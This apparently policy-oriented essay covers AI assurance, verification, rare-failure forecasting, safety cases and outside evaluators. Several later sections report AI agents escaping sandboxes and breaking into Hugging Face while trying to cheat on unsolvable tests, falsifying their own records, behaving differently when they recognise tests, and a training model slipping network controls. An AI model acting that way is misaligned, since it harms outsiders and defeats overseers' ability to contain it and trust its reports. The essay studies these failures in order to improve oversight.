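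The department considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals because good practice is still developing and certifying a method might suggest a consensus that does not exist. This seems sensible, but certifying people also has limits, because a qualified assessor who knows a great deal about bias in hiring software may know nothing about laser scanners.

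In June 2026, a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on this plan. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), its first-year tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and map the information they need from clients.

The remaining difficulty is that if a company chooses and pays its assessor, the assessor has a reason to keep the company happy. The word "clients" suggests this relationship, and the roadmap likewise describes those who buy assurance as customers. A code of ethics may help an honest assessor resist pressure, but it does not stop the company from hiring someone more agreeable next time.

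Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported it as just under the legal limit when it was above. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants went on to pollute less.

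The safety of a driverless car is harder to measure than pollution, so repeating an assessment would cost more and be less conclusive. But a government could copy the way the auditors were paid. It could charge a fee to every company that applies for approval and use the money to pay assessors the companies did not choose.

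## General-purpose AI agents

An AI agent can attempt almost any computer task that a person can describe, such as planning a holiday or repairing a program. Most agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The model receives the task and writes a command. Other software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command. Some agents can repeat this cycle for days.

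All four premises behind a prediction are harder to support for a general-purpose agent than for the hospital shuttle. The shuttle's builder could write down what safe driving meant on one route. An agent gets a new task from every user, and users leave out most of what they take for granted. For example, someone who asks for a missing file does not tell the agent not to break into another company's computers to get it. The operating conditions are also unrestricted, because an agent with internet access may come across any website, program or other agent.

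Exact proofs about the network itself are not yet feasible, because language models are far larger than almost anything in the verification competitions. Testing cannot replace such proofs. By the 3/T rule, a million test tasks without a serious failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as three per million. At that rate, a billion tasks from users would lead to 3,000 serious failures. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a collection of views, the researcher Joshua Clymer describes the same problem, in which a failure can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

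Developers also replace their models every few months or even weeks, and a new version can be worse than the old one. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's explanation that the new model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. Good test results for GPT-6 Astra would not have justified releasing its successor.

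### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to get guarantees for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will not.

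Suppose an agent orders insulin for a hospital. In the world model, the hospital uses at most 15 vials a day and deliveries take at most four days. The specification is that the hospital never runs out. The hospital could use 60 vials in four days, so the verifier accepts a plan only if the agent always reorders before the stock falls below 60. If one delivery in 1,000 takes longer than four days, the verifier can still show that the hospital runs out after at most one order in 1,000.

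The best argument for this proposal is that nobody has to understand the network. The verifier can check each plan before the agent carries it out, however large the model that produced it, and the check still works after the developer replaces the model. The agent can also do the hard work of finding the proof, as language models do for software. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that a proof is harder to cheat on than a test because it has to cover every case.

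*Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests a more ambitious approach, demonstrated on a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated system turned what the network had learned into readable code, and a formal proof showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, but concludes that it should be illegal to deploy human-level AI without at least a quantitative safety limit, as it is for drugs. Nobody has defined a fair summary or dangerous advice as exactly as addition, so readable code would solve only part of the problem.

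### Whether a world model can be good enough

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, software could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. In another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker makes the same point about microbiology and says that nobody knows the function of about 40% of RNA.

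Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not be complete, but it has to cover the effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, overestimate the danger. The insulin agent's verifier needs only a generous limit on daily use, not a theory of diabetes. This reply is good for narrow tasks but much weaker for an agent that answers biologists' questions, because the harm depends on what someone later does in a laboratory, and the only cautious limit might be to refuse to answer.

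The effect of an imperfect world model is easy to calculate. Let ε be the verifier's limit on the probability of harm, and let δ be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Then:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

A proof might reduce ε, the probability of harm if the world model is correct, to one in a billion. But if there is a 1% chance (δ) that the world model is wrong, the upper bound on the probability of real harm is still about 1%. Estimating δ takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether test conditions resemble real use.

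Harm is also hard to specify. The insulin agent could satisfy its specification by buying up all the insulin in the region and leaving other hospitals without any. One remedy is to limit how much a plan may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. A verifier could then reject the insulin plan because it makes shortages elsewhere more likely. But somebody still has to list those shortages among the harms. People also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, because a proof cannot determine that.

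### What Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this idea. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans.

The programme has since moved away from that aim. In November 2025 Dalrymple, then its director, explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the project because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, his successor, Ammann, reports that £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. She also writes that international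 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

*Safeguarded AI*, the web page for ARIA's programme, gives another reason. The original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but events have ruled that out, and a gatekeeper cannot protect people from an agent that someone else runs without one.

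ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its main application. It is funding eight projects in that field, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. A team from an earlier round interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and is now working with industrial partners. This work is useful, but it has not yet produced a general-purpose agent that works under a guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

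The change of direction makes sense. Verified software has withstood sustained attacks in an American military project, even on a helicopter with people aboard, and AI could make such software much cheaper. However, the programme now mostly verifies what agents produce, such as code, and this does not show how the agents themselves will behave. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified tools but denies that they can replace work on making AI safe. Ammann herself says it is an open question how much the approach will depend on the agents being reliable.

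### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Another approach is to accept that a model will sometimes fail and estimate how often. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that nearly always gets a safe answer may get a harmful one once in a million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. In a small test, this probability may be too low for any query to produce a harmful answer. But it varies between queries, and the highest values in the test help estimate how high it will get among the millions of queries that users will send.

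The method converts each probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Researchers fit a line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the fraction of queries that would score even higher.

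In terms of probabilities, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the queries become ten times rarer. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is that it will shrink by a third again at each further step:

| How rare such a query is | Its chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
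|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A thousand test queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answer, but the worst query in a million would produce one about once in 15 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. If the exponent shrank by only a quarter at each step, the worst query would produce a harmful answer once in 49 attempts.

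Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviour so rare that they expected less than one case in the test set. They report that their method effectively predicted how often dangerous queries would occur in deployment. A rival method, which assumed a log-normal distribution, moderately underestimated the worst queries and severely underestimated the number of dangerous ones. Most harmful outputs were too improbable to compare as whole texts, so this part of the study measured the probability of keywords that indicate harm. It is therefore better evidence about single answers than about an agent's conduct over several days.

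The method needs an elicitation probability for each test query. By the 3/T rule, finding a one-in-a-million answer by repeating the query takes about three million attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate this probability with fewer attempts. Researchers steer the model towards harmful answers and then correct for the steering, so an answer that steering makes 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a case.

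The same paper points out that Jones and colleagues assume access to the distribution of inputs after deployment. Nobody has this for an agent, partly because the agent's own actions affect which inputs it receives next. Someone must also have defined the harmful behaviour beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed, when staff tried it out, in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on these failures.

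Forecasts from tests also assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in one task out of 1,000 when it treats the task as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of one in 10,000, which is a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make testers more confident in this figure without correcting it.

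### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and most were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested this isolation. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service they could use from the sandbox, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

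Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The test's makers had unintentionally given many of these agents tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass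 a test, and nobody had told them to attack it.

The safety of the tests depended partly on the agents being isolated. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses with customers so that the results would show the models' full ability. It also had a system for monitoring the reasoning that models write down as they work, but did not use it on these tests. Both choices are easier to defend if the agents cannot get out. The testers also relied on the agents working separately. If they had, the 1,200 runs would have been independent trials, but one agent's discovery could help all the others.

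OpenAI had warnings before the breach. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the internal service. Staff repaired it, and the security tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. A better sandbox might have prevented the breach, and so might someone who understood these signs and had the authority to stop the tests.

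The breach also casts doubt on the safety of testing itself. A capable agent can harm outsiders during a test, whereas a crash on a test track rarely hurts anyone outside it. Developers therefore need good reason to trust the containment before they have measured what the agent can do.

The agents knew they were taking a test because they had read a published description of it, and they wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Some then looked for ways to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Knowing about the test made the agents behave worse, although the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises one.

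After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A failure rate measured in one setup may therefore be off by a factor of 100 in another, which is a serious problem for any forecast that assumes the two are alike. The comparison does not measure how often models behave well only because they recognise a test.

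The outside investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, but the main finding does not depend on exact numbers.

### Safety cases during training

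*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as being at an early stage. One difficulty is that a safety case applies to a stated setting, but a general-purpose agent could be used in almost any setting. A safety case is easier to make for a training run, because the developer decides which computers and networks the agent can use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has planned sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than today's, with a focus on autonomy and loss of control.

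In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety cases for the training of new models. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced them and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to escape the sandbox, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

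Such attempts are better evidence of the sandbox's security than an engineer's opinion, but they find only the flaws that those models can find. On 20 September, two months after OpenAI discovered the first breach, a model in training again got past the network controls and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The company has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

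This is run-time assurance with an unusually simple fallback, because a training run, unlike a lander, can stop at any moment. But a person or an automated system has to order the stop. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Making a pause the default is an improvement, because on 27 June the system raised an alarm and people decided to continue.

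OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company tested this on an incident it already understood, and a new one would be harder to catch. The monitoring also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, so a model that plans to cheat is much easier to catch if it says so there.

OpenAI largely judges its own safety cases. Its internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but the body would set standards for its own founders.

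### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
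| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

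Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. These are better terms than many outside assessors get, and the work on hidden misbehaviour addresses a question that ordinary tests cannot answer.

The evaluators still have much less access than an employee. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. thezvi also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with METR's report on the breach, say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, reports seeing outside auditors negotiate over small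 improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so the access may widen. In their current form, they could reveal that a training run produced a dangerous model, but they are much less likely to reveal what went wrong on 27 June, when the tests continued even though an alarm had worked.
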